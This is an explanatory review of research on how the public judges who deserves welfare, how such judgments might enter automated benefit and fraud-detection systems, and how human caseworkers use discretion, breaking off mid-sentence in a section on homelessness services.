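# Do automated aid and benefits systems encode folk judgments of who deserves help?

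## How people judge who deserves help

Welfare deservingness is how much people think someone merits help from the community. When two unemployed people have equal need, people on average would sooner help one who lost his job in staff cuts than one who resigned. In *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021) asked Americans and Germans what share of his old salary an unemployed man should receive. Respondents gave a man who had resigned about ten percentage points less than one whose company had let him go. The usual explanation, which Fink and colleagues (2023) give in *The Deserving and the Undeserving*, is that people support payments to claimants they consider unlucky and often reject them for claimants they consider lazy.

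Such opinions are lay, or folk, judgments because members of the public form them without studying a case file or applying official rules. They matter for automated welfare systems because agencies now use software to determine eligibility, choose which claimants to check for fraud and divide scarce aid, and software can sort people by the same facts that influence the public. Many of these facts also influence language models and caseworkers, the officials who decide individual claims.

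The law determines who is entitled to help, but people may disapprove of a claimant who meets every legal condition or sympathize with one who does not. Legal rules and public judgments do overlap. Van der Meer and Reeskens (2021) explain in *Welfare Chauvinism in the Face of Ethnic Diversity* that in 2014 the Netherlands paid unemployed people 70 percent of their last income if they lived in the country, had worked there for at least 26 weeks, were not to blame for losing the job and kept applying for new ones. Most people would find the conditions about blame and effort natural. The law did not distinguish between migrants who had lived in the country for five years and those who had lived there for twelve, though Dutch respondents did. Public opinion also shapes the rules over time. Governments tend to impose job-search demands on the young unemployed first and often exempt older workers,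 and Knotz and colleagues connect such choices to how the public sees each group.

### The five criteria

The sociologist Wim van Oorschot gave the best-known account of how people judge who deserves help. In *Who should get what, and why* (2000), he drew on Dutch survey work and earlier studies to name five criteria, whose initials spell CARIN. *The Social Legitimacy of Targeted Welfare* (2017), which he edited with Femke Roosma and others, developed the scheme.

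- Control: people give less to those they hold responsible for their own need. A worker who lost a job after an injury does better than someone unwilling to work.
- Attitude: likeable, grateful and compliant claimants do better than demanding ones. A claimant who calls benefits generous aid should, on this account, get more sympathy than one who says he earned them by paying taxes.
- Reciprocity: people favor those who have contributed before or may contribute later, such as a pensioner after a long working life.
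- Identity: people favor those who are closer to "us". Birthplace or ethnicity often marks the boundary, but class or gender can do so as well.
- Need: greater hardship makes a stronger claim, so a father of three should get more than a single man on the same income.

Laenen and Roosma, in *Who should get what and why*, describe the public as scoring groups of claimants on these criteria. People cannot observe "control" or "reciprocity" directly, so they infer them from facts about a claimant, here called deservingness cues. One cue can affect judgments on several criteria. Old age, for example, suggests that a person cannot help being out of work and has already paid in. Sex and family status can also serve as cues. *Ukrainian Refugees and Welfare Deservingness* (2025), an analysis of British government discussions, applies the control criterion to refugees on the expectation that women,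 children and old people look less able to influence their situation.

### How Europeans rank groups in need

If people apply the criteria to whole groups, the same groups should seem more deserving in every country. Old people cannot help their age, have mostly earned their share, have extra needs and are "our" parents and grandparents. Few doubt that sick and disabled people are in need through no choice of their own. The public is less sure of this for the unemployed. Immigrants do badly on identity and reciprocity, and many people think they brought their dependence on themselves by moving. Van Oorschot (2005), in *Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness*, predicted this order, from old people down to immigrants, and checked it against the European Values Study of 1999/2000, using national samples totalling 23,852 people in 18 countries. The survey asked how concerned respondents felt about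 the living conditions of each group in their country, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

In thirteen countries the averages fell in the predicted order. In the other five (Denmark, Austria, Ireland, Italy and Greece), old people tied with the sick and disabled at the top. Immigrants came last in every country. The order hardly changed with respondents' sex, income, education or religion. In two small exceptions, unemployed respondents put the unemployed level with disabled people, and students and young people put disabled people slightly above the old.

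The distances between the groups varied much more across countries than their order did. Concern for immigrants was on average 1.1 points lower than concern for old people, with a gap of about 0.6 in Spain and over 1.8 in Hungary. Some 29 percent of respondents were equally concerned about both, and about 4 percent were more concerned about immigrants. In Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, the main divide was between old, sick and disabled people on one side and the unemployed and immigrants on the other. In Eastern Europe, levels of concern for old, sick and disabled people were similar, and concern for immigrants was much lower. Van Oorschot speculates that people with little to share keep it for their own group, while people in rich countries think more about who is able to work. He could not test this properly with only 18 countries. In a 2006 article on the same survey, van Oorschot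 reports that people attach more conditions to help in poorer countries, in countries with lower unemployment, and where they trust each other and the state less. He found no relation with the type of welfare state or how much it spent.

Concern is an imperfect measure of deservingness, since a respondent might worry about old people simply because pensions are low. Van Oorschot replies that concern was highest for the groups that European welfare states already protect best, the opposite of what we would expect if low benefits were driving the concern. This is a good reply, but the question didn't mention benefits, and the answers are more than 25 years old. Later experiments measure judgments of deservingness more directly.

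### The deservingness heuristic

The Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his coworkers argue that people judge who deserves help using a mental shortcut, the deservingness heuristic. On their account, a person first classifies a claimant as lazy or unlucky, then reacts emotionally and forms an opinion with little further thought. In *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare* (2010), Petersen, Togeby and colleagues argue that relevant cues in the media or public debate trigger this shortcut regardless of a person's political values.

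In *Who Deserves Help*, Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012) found in four studies across two cultures that beliefs about how hard recipients try to find work drove opinions about welfare. Those beliefs affected how much anger and compassion people felt, and these emotions in turn shaped their opinions, independently of ideology. The emotions also influenced how easily people formed an opinion, which is part of the argument that the judgment is automatic.

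Two further experiments show that the cues can produce broad agreement. Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues (2007), in *Hvem fortjener velfærd* ("Who deserves welfare"), asked Danes whether to tighten the work requirements for people on social assistance, and varied the description of the recipient. Respondents rejected tougher rules for recipients who were middle-aged or older, who had worked for many years, or who had a work injury. A very large majority wanted tougher rules for young recipients, and this agreement held across social backgrounds.

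Lene Aarøe and Petersen then compared Danes with Americans, whose welfare states differ about as much as those of two rich countries can. Without any details about a claimant, Danes were considerably more generous. But according to *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014), an article on a London School of Economics blog, Danes and Americans gave very similar answers once they read that the claimant was unmotivated to find a job, or that he was out of work through bad luck. Aarøe and Petersen take this to mean that the two countries differ mostly in the stereotype people fall back on when they know nothing about a claimant. The same rule of judgment can therefore give harsh or mild results depending on what people assume.

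Petersen and others trace the heuristic to a mechanism for detecting cheaters that evolved among hunter-gatherers. The experiments support this explanation only weakly. An evolved mechanism would explain why Danes and Americans quickly agree, but they might also have learned the heuristic by living in societies built around paid work.

### What each cue costs

Vignette experiments give the clearest measurements of how people judge who deserves help. Respondents read a short description of a fictional claimant whose traits researchers vary at random, so a difference in answers reflects the trait itself rather than other things that usually come with it.

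Knotz and colleagues ran their survey in late 2019 with 360 Americans and 400 Germans, after a pilot with 334 Americans. Every claimant was a 35-year-old man who had earned an average income, and each respondent used a slider to set the benefit for eight of them, from 0 to 100 percent of former salary. Respondents gave about ten percentage points less to claimants who made no effort to find work, and about the same amount less to those who had resigned. Compared with one year of past contributions, two years made no difference, four years raised the benefit only in the United States, and eight years raised it in both countries. Dependants made little difference until the claimant had a partner and three children to support. Gratitude had a small effect in the American sample and no statistically significant effect in the German one.

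Foreign birth also lowered the award, but the effect varied by country of birth. Germans gave Austrian-born men about as much as German-born men, and gave less to men born in Italy, Romania or Morocco. Americans gave Mexican-born men about as much as native-born men, and gave less to men from Vietnam, Pakistan and Canada. The lower awards to Canadians are hard to explain with any simple idea of cultural distance. In the pilot, whose respondents were disproportionately young and college-educated, the effect of foreign birth was negative but not statistically significant.

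A much larger Dutch experiment, in March 2014, had 23,015 native respondents from an online panel run by the television program EenVandaag. Each respondent read about only one claimant, so they could not compare cases. The descriptions combined nine traits in 3,672 possible ways. The claimant was Daan from the Netherlands, Riza from Kosovo, Aron from Surinam, Mohammed from Morocco or Mullah from Afghanistan. The migrants had come as political refugees or as workers, either five or twelve years earlier. Respondents knew that the standard benefit was 70 percent of last income and chose whether the claimant should get more, the same, less, or nothing.

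Van der Meer and Reeskens treat the four answers as one point apart. Not looking for work lowered the average answer by 0.68 points, and losing the job through a lack of professionalism lowered it by 0.45. The answer was 0.27 points lower for a refugee who had arrived twelve years earlier than for Daan, and 0.36 lower for one who had arrived five years earlier. For labor migrants the differences were 0.34 and 0.48. A labor migrant with a blameless record who had arrived five years earlier therefore got about the same answer as a native who had lost his job through a lack of professionalism. Volunteering while looking for work did not raise the answer, and even lowered it by a trivial 0.04.

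In their first article on this experiment, *The Inevitable Deservingness Gap* (2019), Reeskens and van der Meer found that good conduct did not make up for foreign origin. Migrants gained from favorable traits, but natives with the same traits stayed ahead. Panel members sign themselves up and are disproportionately male, older, educated and interested in politics, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for the whole Dutch public. Random assignment still makes the comparison between claimants valid within the panel.

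Other studies suggest that conduct matters more. *Inclusive Redistribution and Perceptions of Membership* (2025), a cross-national study, describes the question as contested. It cites one result in which the public saw second-generation ethnic minorities as equally deserving if they had a record of work and were looking for a job, and another in which a work history narrowed the gap between immigrants and natives but did not close it. The first result concerns people born in the country, which may explain part of the difference. *Race, nationality, and partisanship shape U.S. public support for climate disaster aid* (2026) reports a related pattern in disaster relief. In two survey experiments, researchers asked the same questions about aid after different versions of a scenario about a family, and found that race, nationality and partisanship all affected support.

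### Are there really five criteria?

Knotz and his coauthors designed their experiment to address the criticism that the CARIN criteria overlap. Van Oorschot's definition of attitude covers both a grateful smile and an active search for work. Job search also counts as reciprocity, because it suggests that the claimant will contribute in the future. A researcher who finds that job seekers get more sympathy could therefore attribute this to either criterion. Knotz and his coauthors restrict attitude to words and gestures, restrict reciprocity to past contributions, and add a separate criterion, effort, for what the claimant is doing now. They drop attitude after finding that it plays almost no role in this narrow sense. Their final criteria are need, identity, control, effort and reciprocity (NICER).

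The new list fitted the answers somewhat better in both countries. Some improvement was expected, because it replaces one of the weakest cues with one of the strongest. The evidence against attitude is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on a single sentence about how the claimant regards his benefits. For unemployment, the new list is still more useful than the old one, because it separates what a claimant did in the past from what he is doing now.

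*Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, by Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot, reports on focus groups in three types of welfare state. Participants argued in terms of control, reciprocity and need, but did not use attitude or identity. Yet foreign origin, which is an identity cue, is among the strongest cues in the Dutch experiment. People may be unwilling to voice a preference based on origin in front of others, or unaware that they have it.

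The American study *Who Gets What, According to Whom* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) gave 747 online workers ten choices each between two people who wanted the same service. Respondents almost always ignored race when the description stated it, but they held criminal records against people. Because the American justice system treats racial groups unequally, counting criminal records brought racial disadvantage back into their choices. Their judgments also depended on the service. They thought it fair to consider a poor upbringing when allocating affordable housing but not COVID medication, and they favored old people for palliative care but disfavored them for life-saving treatment. A ranking of who deserves help that is drawn from pensions and unemployment benefits therefore should not be used to allocate hospital beds.

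*Mapping the meanings of welfare deservingness* (2026) argues that people who give the same survey answer about who deserves welfare may mean different things by it. One person's answer may be about economic redistribution and another's about cultural values.

### Beyond rich Western countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Europe and North America. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how language models divide aid, accordingly describes the criteria as those Western publics use to judge claimants. If the criteria come from an evolved heuristic, they should hold everywhere, but agreement between Denmark and the United States is a weak test of that. Knotz and colleagues are cautious even about extending their results to Sweden.

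Differences within Europe give some reason for caution in applying these findings elsewhere. In the 1999/2000 survey, people in the poorer countries ranked the groups in the same order, but the gaps between groups and the overall strictness differed. The usual measures of control and reciprocity also assume formal jobs that people can quit and recorded contributions. Where most people farm or trade informally, respondents may care just as much about blame and effort but judge them from other facts, so a finding that "quitting a job" lowers support would be of little use there.

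### Bias or fairness?

The criteria describe how people judge, and *Settlement deservingness perceptions of climate change, economic, and political migrant groups* (2025) states explicitly that the theory does not advocate any of them.

Control, effort and reciprocity are the easiest criteria to defend. A common fund depends on people working if they can, so contributors have a fair complaint against someone who could support himself but chooses not to. Hannan and colleagues summarize a related idea from economics, equality of opportunity, which holds that outcomes may depend on effort but should not depend on circumstances such as race. By that standard, a benefits system can fairly pay a man less because he refuses to look for work, but it is biased if it pays him less because he was born in Morocco.

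The migrant penalty remained when vignettes varied blame, employment record and job search independently of origin. It also applied to refugees, who hardly chose their situation. Defenders of the penalty might argue that newcomers have paid in for less time, and the Dutch result gives them a little support, since respondents treated recent arrivals worse.

Even criteria that look defensible are hard to apply fairly, because the public seldom has the necessary facts. Someone who "quit" may have been escaping a dangerous workplace or caring for a sick parent, and people who don't know this rely on a stereotype instead. A reasonable principle can then produce biased judgments. Lukk raises a version of this worry about language models, asking whether they should copy human severity toward people whose need stems from mistakes or addiction.

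In a 2026 Belgian study, David De Coninck and colleagues asked 3,000 adults how acceptable they found discrimination on grounds of ethnicity, religion and language. According to the abstract in *New article on discrimination and deservingness*, from the Brussels research group BRISPO, respondents who stressed migrants' willingness to integrate, their cultural similarity or their responsibility for having migrated were more accepting of discrimination. Those who stressed migrants' contributions to society were less accepting. De Coninck and his coauthors conclude that people can use the language of deservingness to present exclusion as fair. The survey cannot show whether the principle or the wish to exclude came first. But because different criteria were linked to opposite attitudes toward discrimination, it is probably a mistake to judge "the deservingness criteria" as a whole.

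### Cues and their direction

The table lists the cues by their effect on support for cash benefits, using the recast criteria where these are clearer.

| Cue | Criterion | Effect on lay judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, or lost the job through own fault | Control | Lowers it strongly |
| Not looking for work | Effort | Lowers it strongly |
| Long record of work and contributions | Reciprocity | Raises it |
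| Foreign birth | Identity | Usually lowers it; varies by country of origin |
| Recent arrival, or migration for work | Identity, reciprocity, control | Lowers it further |
| Old age | Control, reciprocity, identity, need | Raises it |
| Youth | Control, reciprocity | Lowers it |
| Sickness or disability | Control, need | Raises it, less so if the person seems to blame |
| Many dependants | Need | Raises it weakly |
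| Expressed gratitude | Attitude | Little or no effect |

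## How such judgments could enter an automated system, and how to tell

Critics of automated welfare mostly argue from history. According to the philanthropy site Giving Compass, some American politicians in the 1800s wanted to help only poor people who agreed to live in a poorhouse, where conditions were bad enough to deter anyone they considered lazy. Later in the century, the "scientific charity" movement collected data and opened case files to decide who deserved help. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), calls today's eligibility software and risk scores a "digital poorhouse". She argues that they continue the work of these older institutions and draw "ever-finer moral distinctions" between the deserving and undeserving poor. In an extract from the book, *The Digital Poorhouse* (2018), she describes a loop in which agencies watch groups seen as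 undeserving more closely, collect more data about them as a result, and use that data to justify watching them further.

The legal scholar Michele Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, writes that American agencies build their systems on a "fraud-first presumption", the assumption that claimants are likely to cheat. One of her examples, from before the software existed, is *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to make home visits a condition of welfare and remarked on the claimant's "attitude" and "belligerency". Attitude is also one of the CARIN criteria. Mike Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, agrees that old suspicions persist but thinks artificial intelligence has changed little. In his view, agencies bring their existing attitudes to whatever technology they buy.

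All three writers have more evidence that governments distrust poor people in general than that software sorts claimants by the cues the public uses. A system encodes a lay judgment only if it treats claimants differently according to a deservingness cue. Treating every claimant as a suspect is harsh, but it doesn't meet that condition. A reviewer of Eubanks in Pacific Standard (*How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, 2018) had a related doubt, and thought the digital poorhouse became distinctly modern only in her last case, a child-safety score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

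### Other explanations

An accurate score can also treat groups unequally. If one group makes mistakes on its claims more often, a model that ranks people by their true chance of error will flag a larger share of that group, whatever the designers think of it.

An agency may also single out benefit claimants because their cases take less staff time. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is an American tax refund for low-paid workers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people who claim it more often than most other taxpayers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that examiners can close an average EITC audit in five hours, while the returns of very rich people take far longer. It also estimates that 32 percent of EITC payments in 2022 were improper, many because of honest mistakes. An agency short of staff could choose these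 audits without any opinion about who deserves the money.

Some wrong decisions come from ordinary errors in a system's design or data. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. As Gilman explains, it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so a claimant who truthfully reported a week without pay seemed to be lying. It also lacked records that staff had failed to transfer correctly from the old system. A state review of more than 22,000 of its fraud findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. The averaging mistake could affect anyone with irregular work, regardless of public sympathy. Gilman also notes that social insurance for workers has generally carried little stigma in the United States. Unemployment insurance belongs to that tradition, so MiDAS is a weak example of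 software that targets people the public considers undeserving.

However, the same system can contain both error and distrust. MiDAS posted questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer used, and recorded fraud when they did not reply. The averaging was a mistake, but someone chose to treat silence as guilt. By contrast, Zajko describes a fraud score in the Dutch region of Walcheren whose results, according to an audit, were "largely randomly determined". Such a score can do a lot of harm, but it cannot consistently favor the people the public favors.

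A system's scores can match lay judgments without having come from them. Suppose a score rates foreign-born claimants as risky. Its designers may have shared the public's preference for natives, but foreign-born claimants may also make more mistakes on forms in a second language. It is easier to tell which explanation is right when the two predict different scores. For example, the public judges people who resign from a job harshly, but they may not misreport their income more often than people who were let go. If a fraud score rose after a resignation, and random checks found no more errors among people who had resigned than among other claimants, accurate prediction would not explain the increase.

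### The ways in

Such judgments enter most openly through categories written into law. A programmer who turns the Dutch rule about blame for losing a job into code copies a judgment that legislators made in public. The software may apply the rule faster or less leniently than a caseworker would, but anyone who objects to the principle has to ask the legislature to change it.

Officials can also choose the indicators themselves. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule that gave students up to 180 points, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents. Holstege and colleagues write that the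 method "lacked justification", though distance makes some sense as an indicator because a false address may well be near the real one. The three indicators also acted as proxies for a non-European migration background, which was not itself an input. In 2024 the education minister apologized for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation. This does not establish that officials chose the indicators because they distrusted migrants.

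Developers train a machine-learning model on past cases instead of giving it such a list of points. Each case has a recorded outcome, called the training label, and the model learns which facts went with which outcome. The label often records what an agency did, which may differ from what happened. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports on an audit of a Latin American government's model for finding children whose rights were at risk. The model's labels counted children who had entered a separation program. Many children suffered severe harm without entering one, because places were short, a judge decided otherwise or the agency never heard of them. Similarly, a welfare investigator who thinks a claimant is cheating may record as fraud what he would call a mistake by someone he likes, and the model is then trained on his opinion as if it were a fact about the claimant.

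Even a neutral model can produce unequal treatment if officials use it on only some people. Zajko's example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that officials aimed at low-income or "problem" neighborhoods. SyRI was separate from the system involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though Zajko's article treats the two as one affair. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, stress that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of that case, so it has little bearing on automated fraud detection in general.

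Governments also decide how severely to punish the people they catch. Michigan demanded penalties of up to 400 percent. Gilman cites an estimate that a Californian on benefits has a 1 in 117 chance of being punished for alleged fraud, compared with 1 in 443,000 for the average American taxpayer. These odds are weak evidence about motive because they don't account for how often each group breaks the rules or how easily an agency can prove it.

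Language models open another route because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including news stories about benefit cheats, charity appeals and arguments about who should get help. A model could pick up the public's cues from such text without anyone writing a rule. Researchers can test whether its answers follow those cues, but tracing an answer back to particular sentences is much harder. Human opinions can also enter through the documents a model is given to process. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) describes a language model that used 37,201 case notes to score 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency by how far each family had strayed from the goals set for it. If caseworkers write more harshly about some families than others, such a score could repeat the difference.

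### Selective labels

Another problem with training labels is that an agency knows the outcome only for people someone earlier chose to investigate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody finds out whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have turned up for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, researchers see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families that staff selected for investigation.

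An example shows how this can create a difference between groups. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants, and 100 people in each group have an error in their claim. An agency investigates 500 people chosen at random from A and 100 chosen at random from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants in error | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 |
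| Apparent error rate if everyone else counts as honest | 5% | 1% |
| Error rate among those investigated | 10% | 10% |

If the agency records everyone it did not investigate as honest, a model trained on its files will score members of A as five times as risky as members of B. Suppose the agency then divides its next 600 investigations in proportion to these scores. It again checks 500 people from A and 100 from B and finds about 50 and 10 errors, which seems to confirm the model. If it instead checks 600 people from A, the higher-scoring group, it finds about 60 errors in A and none in B. Deleting group membership from the data may not help, since the model can use a proxy such as a postal code.

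The last row of the table suggests a remedy: training the model only on people the agency investigated. This works here because the investigators chose people at random within each group, but real agencies often follow up tips. Suppose neighbors had reported the 100 people from B, and 40 of them turned out to be in error. The files would then show an error rate of 40 percent for B and 10 percent for A, although the true rates are still equal. Even accurate tips will give the disliked group a worse record if neighbors report the cheats they dislike and overlook the ones they like.

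Checks that focus on one theme can do the same. Zajko mentions an early Dutch system that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. An agency that spends a year using such clues to find single parents with an undeclared partner will collect many files on single parents whose claims were wrong, but few on people who hide cash earnings, because it was not looking for them. A model trained on those files will treat single parenthood as a warning sign.

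Statistical corrections help only under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a judge, who saw facts missing from the data. Analysts can then calculate only a range of possible results for an algorithm. To get a single figure, they must assume that selection was effectively random among people with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected and of being passed over. By the same reasoning, the first assumption fails if a tip never reaches the database, and the second fails if nobody checks a particular group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew.

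### What each test can show

According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), there are still few independent evaluations of welfare and employment systems in use. Researchers can usually run only the tests that the available data allow.

Reading the rules or weights is the most direct method. Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, and its variables included gender and care duties. If the formula is simple, a reader can see how much each fact counts and in which direction. The method works less well for models that combine hundreds of variables. It also works less well for proxies, since nothing in DUO's formula, for example, refers to origin.

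A counterfactual test changes one characteristic of a case and holds the rest fixed, much as the vignette experiments did with human respondents. If the output changes, that characteristic affected it, but even if the output stays the same, the system may still single out the same group through other characteristics. For example, changing a student's country of birth would not have changed his DUO score.

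Comparing selection rates can reveal such routes. Holstege and colleagues had no data on individual students' origins, so they used a program to sort the 2014 students into clusters that the score treated differently, and estimated each cluster's makeup from national statistics. In one cluster, the score classed 50 percent of students as high risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European migration background. In another, made up entirely of university students, the figures were 3 and 10 percent. But DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179 students, so the comparison cannot show whether the students the score flagged broke the rules more often.

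A random audit sample can answer that question, because the agency selects people by chance. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses about 148 million American tax returns, mainly from 2014, and nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. It audited about 3.0 percent of Black EITC claimants and 1.0 percent of other EITC claimants.

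The random audits suggest that real differences account for part of this gap. Auditors rejected at least one claimed child on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. When they picked the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, the audit rates were 2.3 percent for Black claimants and 1.2 percent for others, a smaller gap than the real one. When they picked the returns with the most unpaid tax of any kind, the rates were 0.7 percent for Black claimants and 1.6 percent for others, because the largest sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Much of the gap therefore came from the decision to pursue wrongly claimed credits.

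Random audits are expensive, and they cannot show whether the rules themselves are fair. Elzayn and colleagues note that an unmarried person cannot claim a partner's child for the credit, even if he helps support the child. Black Americans marry less often, which probably contributes to their higher error rate.

Evidence that a system's rules descend from folk judgments has to come mainly from what the designers said and wrote. A memo showing that an official added an indicator because he thought migrants abuse benefits would be strong evidence, though officials may also write down a more respectable reason than the real one. Governments often keep such material secret. The Dutch government withheld SyRI's methods so as not to help criminals, and the IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential for a similar reason. According to public documents, the IRS's main program for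 auditing EITC claimants looks for people who do not qualify for the credits they claim. That aim could reflect distrust of poor claimants, but it could also reflect a wish to reduce a high error rate through cheap audits by mail.

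## What human caseworkers do

Whether software makes welfare decisions more biased depends on how caseworkers would have decided without it. Their judgments also matter because many models are trained on their past decisions.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of this work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and social workers, who deal directly with citizens. They have a good deal of freedom, which Lipsky calls discretion, to decide what kind of rewards and sanctions people get, and how much of each. A rule may require a caseworker to stop a benefit when a claimant misses an appointment without good cause, but the caseworker still has to decide whether trouble with a babysitter is a good cause.

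Caseworkers usually have more clients than they can help properly. Jilke and Tummers (2018) explain in *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?* that caseworkers cope partly by giving some clients more time and effort than others, and that they often favor those who seem deserving. In one study the paper cites, vocational rehabilitation counselors cut through red tape for clients they thought worthy, kept their cases open longer and came in on a weekend to help a client move. Employers can reinforce this habit. Earlier research by Tummers found that supervisors gave higher performance ratings to staff who put motivated clients first.

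Lack of time can also lead to what Lipsky called creaming, in which staff pick the clients most likely to succeed by the agency's measures. If an employment office counts job placements, its staff have a reason to help the people easiest to place, whatever the staff think of them.

When officials explain their choices to each other, they use arguments much like the public's. *Which client is worthy of using discretion* (Berg, 2024) examines a Dutch policy experiment in which officials from different departments discussed which clients should get a flexible reading of the eligibility rules. One group defended clients as victims of circumstances or as good citizens, arguments that correspond roughly to the control and reciprocity criteria. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) reports that agencies often ration such exceptions because frequent ones make decisions less consistent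 and can let in bias.

### Sanctions in Florida

The best-known experiment on caseworkers and race took place in Florida, where a whole family could immediately lose its cash aid for failing to meet work requirements. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) asked case managers whether they would recommend this sanction for fictional clients. Houser (2008), a member of the team, gave the details in a conference presentation of the same name.

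Each case manager read two cases, each in a randomly assigned version. In the first, a single mother missed a week of community service work because she no longer trusted the person looking after her child. Her name was Emily O'Brien or Sonya Perez, and she either had one child or had four and was pregnant with a fifth. In the second, a mother of two skipped a job interview because she had heard that a better position might open up. Her name was Emily O'Brien or Lakisha Williams, and in some versions she had received a sanction two months earlier. The researchers treated the large family and the earlier sanction as discrediting details.

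The table gives the estimated chance that a typical case manager would recommend a sanction.

| Client | First case (Hispanic or white name) | Second case (Black or white name) |
|---|---|---|
| White name, no discrediting detail | 14% | 67% |
| White name, discrediting detail | 21% | 75% |
| Minority name, no discrediting detail | 39% | 66% |
| Minority name, discrediting detail | 47% | 97% |

In the second case, a Black name made no difference by itself, but a Black client with an earlier sanction was almost certain to get another. An earlier sanction raised the likelihood only slightly for a white client. Schram and his coauthors conclude that discrediting details hurt minority clients and not white ones. The first case fits this conclusion less well, because the Hispanic name alone accounted for most of the increase and the large family added about as much for either name. Each analysis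 included only about 95 case managers, or roughly 24 per version, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. White case managers were no harsher toward minority clients than their nonwhite colleagues were. Case managers with more than two years' experience were less likely to recommend sanctions.

The researchers also checked state records of single mothers who entered the program in 2001 and 2002. Hispanic clients received sanctions at about the same rate as white clients, whatever the size of their families. Among women who returned for a second period on welfare, the sanction rate was 19 percent higher for Black clients than for white clients, after adjustment for earlier sanctions, age, education, income and local conditions. An earlier sanction again made more difference for Black clients than for white ones. The records support the experiment's findings about Black clients, though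 the adjustments did not include how often each woman broke the rules.

Fording, Soss and Schram (2011) found in *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment* that the effect of race on sanctions depended heavily on the client's other characteristics, on local politics and on how much control the state had given local officials.

### Mixed results in Europe

Pedersen, Stritch and Thuesen (2018) found a similar penalty in Denmark, where caseworkers were more likely to recommend sanctions for ethnic minority clients than for ethnic Danes. But *Disciplining the strong?* (Niels Bjørn Grund Petersen, 2021) found that Danish caseworkers with highly vulnerable clients were less likely to sanction those of non-Western origin. Perhaps these caseworkers saw minority status as one more hardship. If so, minority status can raise or lower a caseworker's sympathy, depending on the setting.

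In a much larger Dutch experiment, Raaphorst, Ashikali and Groeneveld surveyed 3,109 officials in different kinds of public organizations. They expected officials from lower-status groups to discriminate less. They found some evidence of discrimination, but describe their results as mixed.

### Who gets extra help

Jilke and Tummers showed 349 American teachers three pairs of fictional students and asked which student in each pair they would help if they had time for only one. The descriptions varied effort, grades, race and gender independently, so a student could be lazy and still be near the top of the class.

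Need had by far the largest effect. Teachers were 34 percentage points more likely to choose a student in the bottom 5 percent of the class than one in the top 5 percent, so there was no sign of creaming, or favoring the strongest students. Compared with a "somewhat lazy" student, they were 6 points more likely to choose a hard-working one and 9 points more likely to choose one who was neither. They apparently held laziness against students but gave no extra credit for unusual effort. They were also 12 points more likely to choose Black students, and 9 points more likely to choose Hispanic students, than white students. Gender made almost no difference.

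The preference for minority students is the opposite of what happened in Florida. Jilke and Tummers suggest that teachers see these students as disadvantaged and so in need of help. Teachers may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey, and tutoring a struggling student fits a teacher's job more naturally than forgiving a missed interview fits a welfare official's. Still, the result is good evidence that not every official shares the public's preference for its own group.

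How much a person's need matters can depend on what the official is handing out, even within one office. In *Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (2022), a pair of survey experiments with Swedish employment officers, jobseekers in greater need got more of the officers' time but were no more likely to get a place in a training program.

### Discretion as expertise

Caseworkers may also depart from the usual rule because they know something useful about a client. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, looked for evidence of this in records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for deciding who got what. The main choice was between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers longer, more intensive support.

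The researchers first fitted short decision trees, each a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions, to imitate the caseworkers' habits. These simple rules matched 9,481 of 12,546 decisions. The researchers treated the other 3,065 as uses of discretion. They then estimated how much each household stood to gain from transitional housing:

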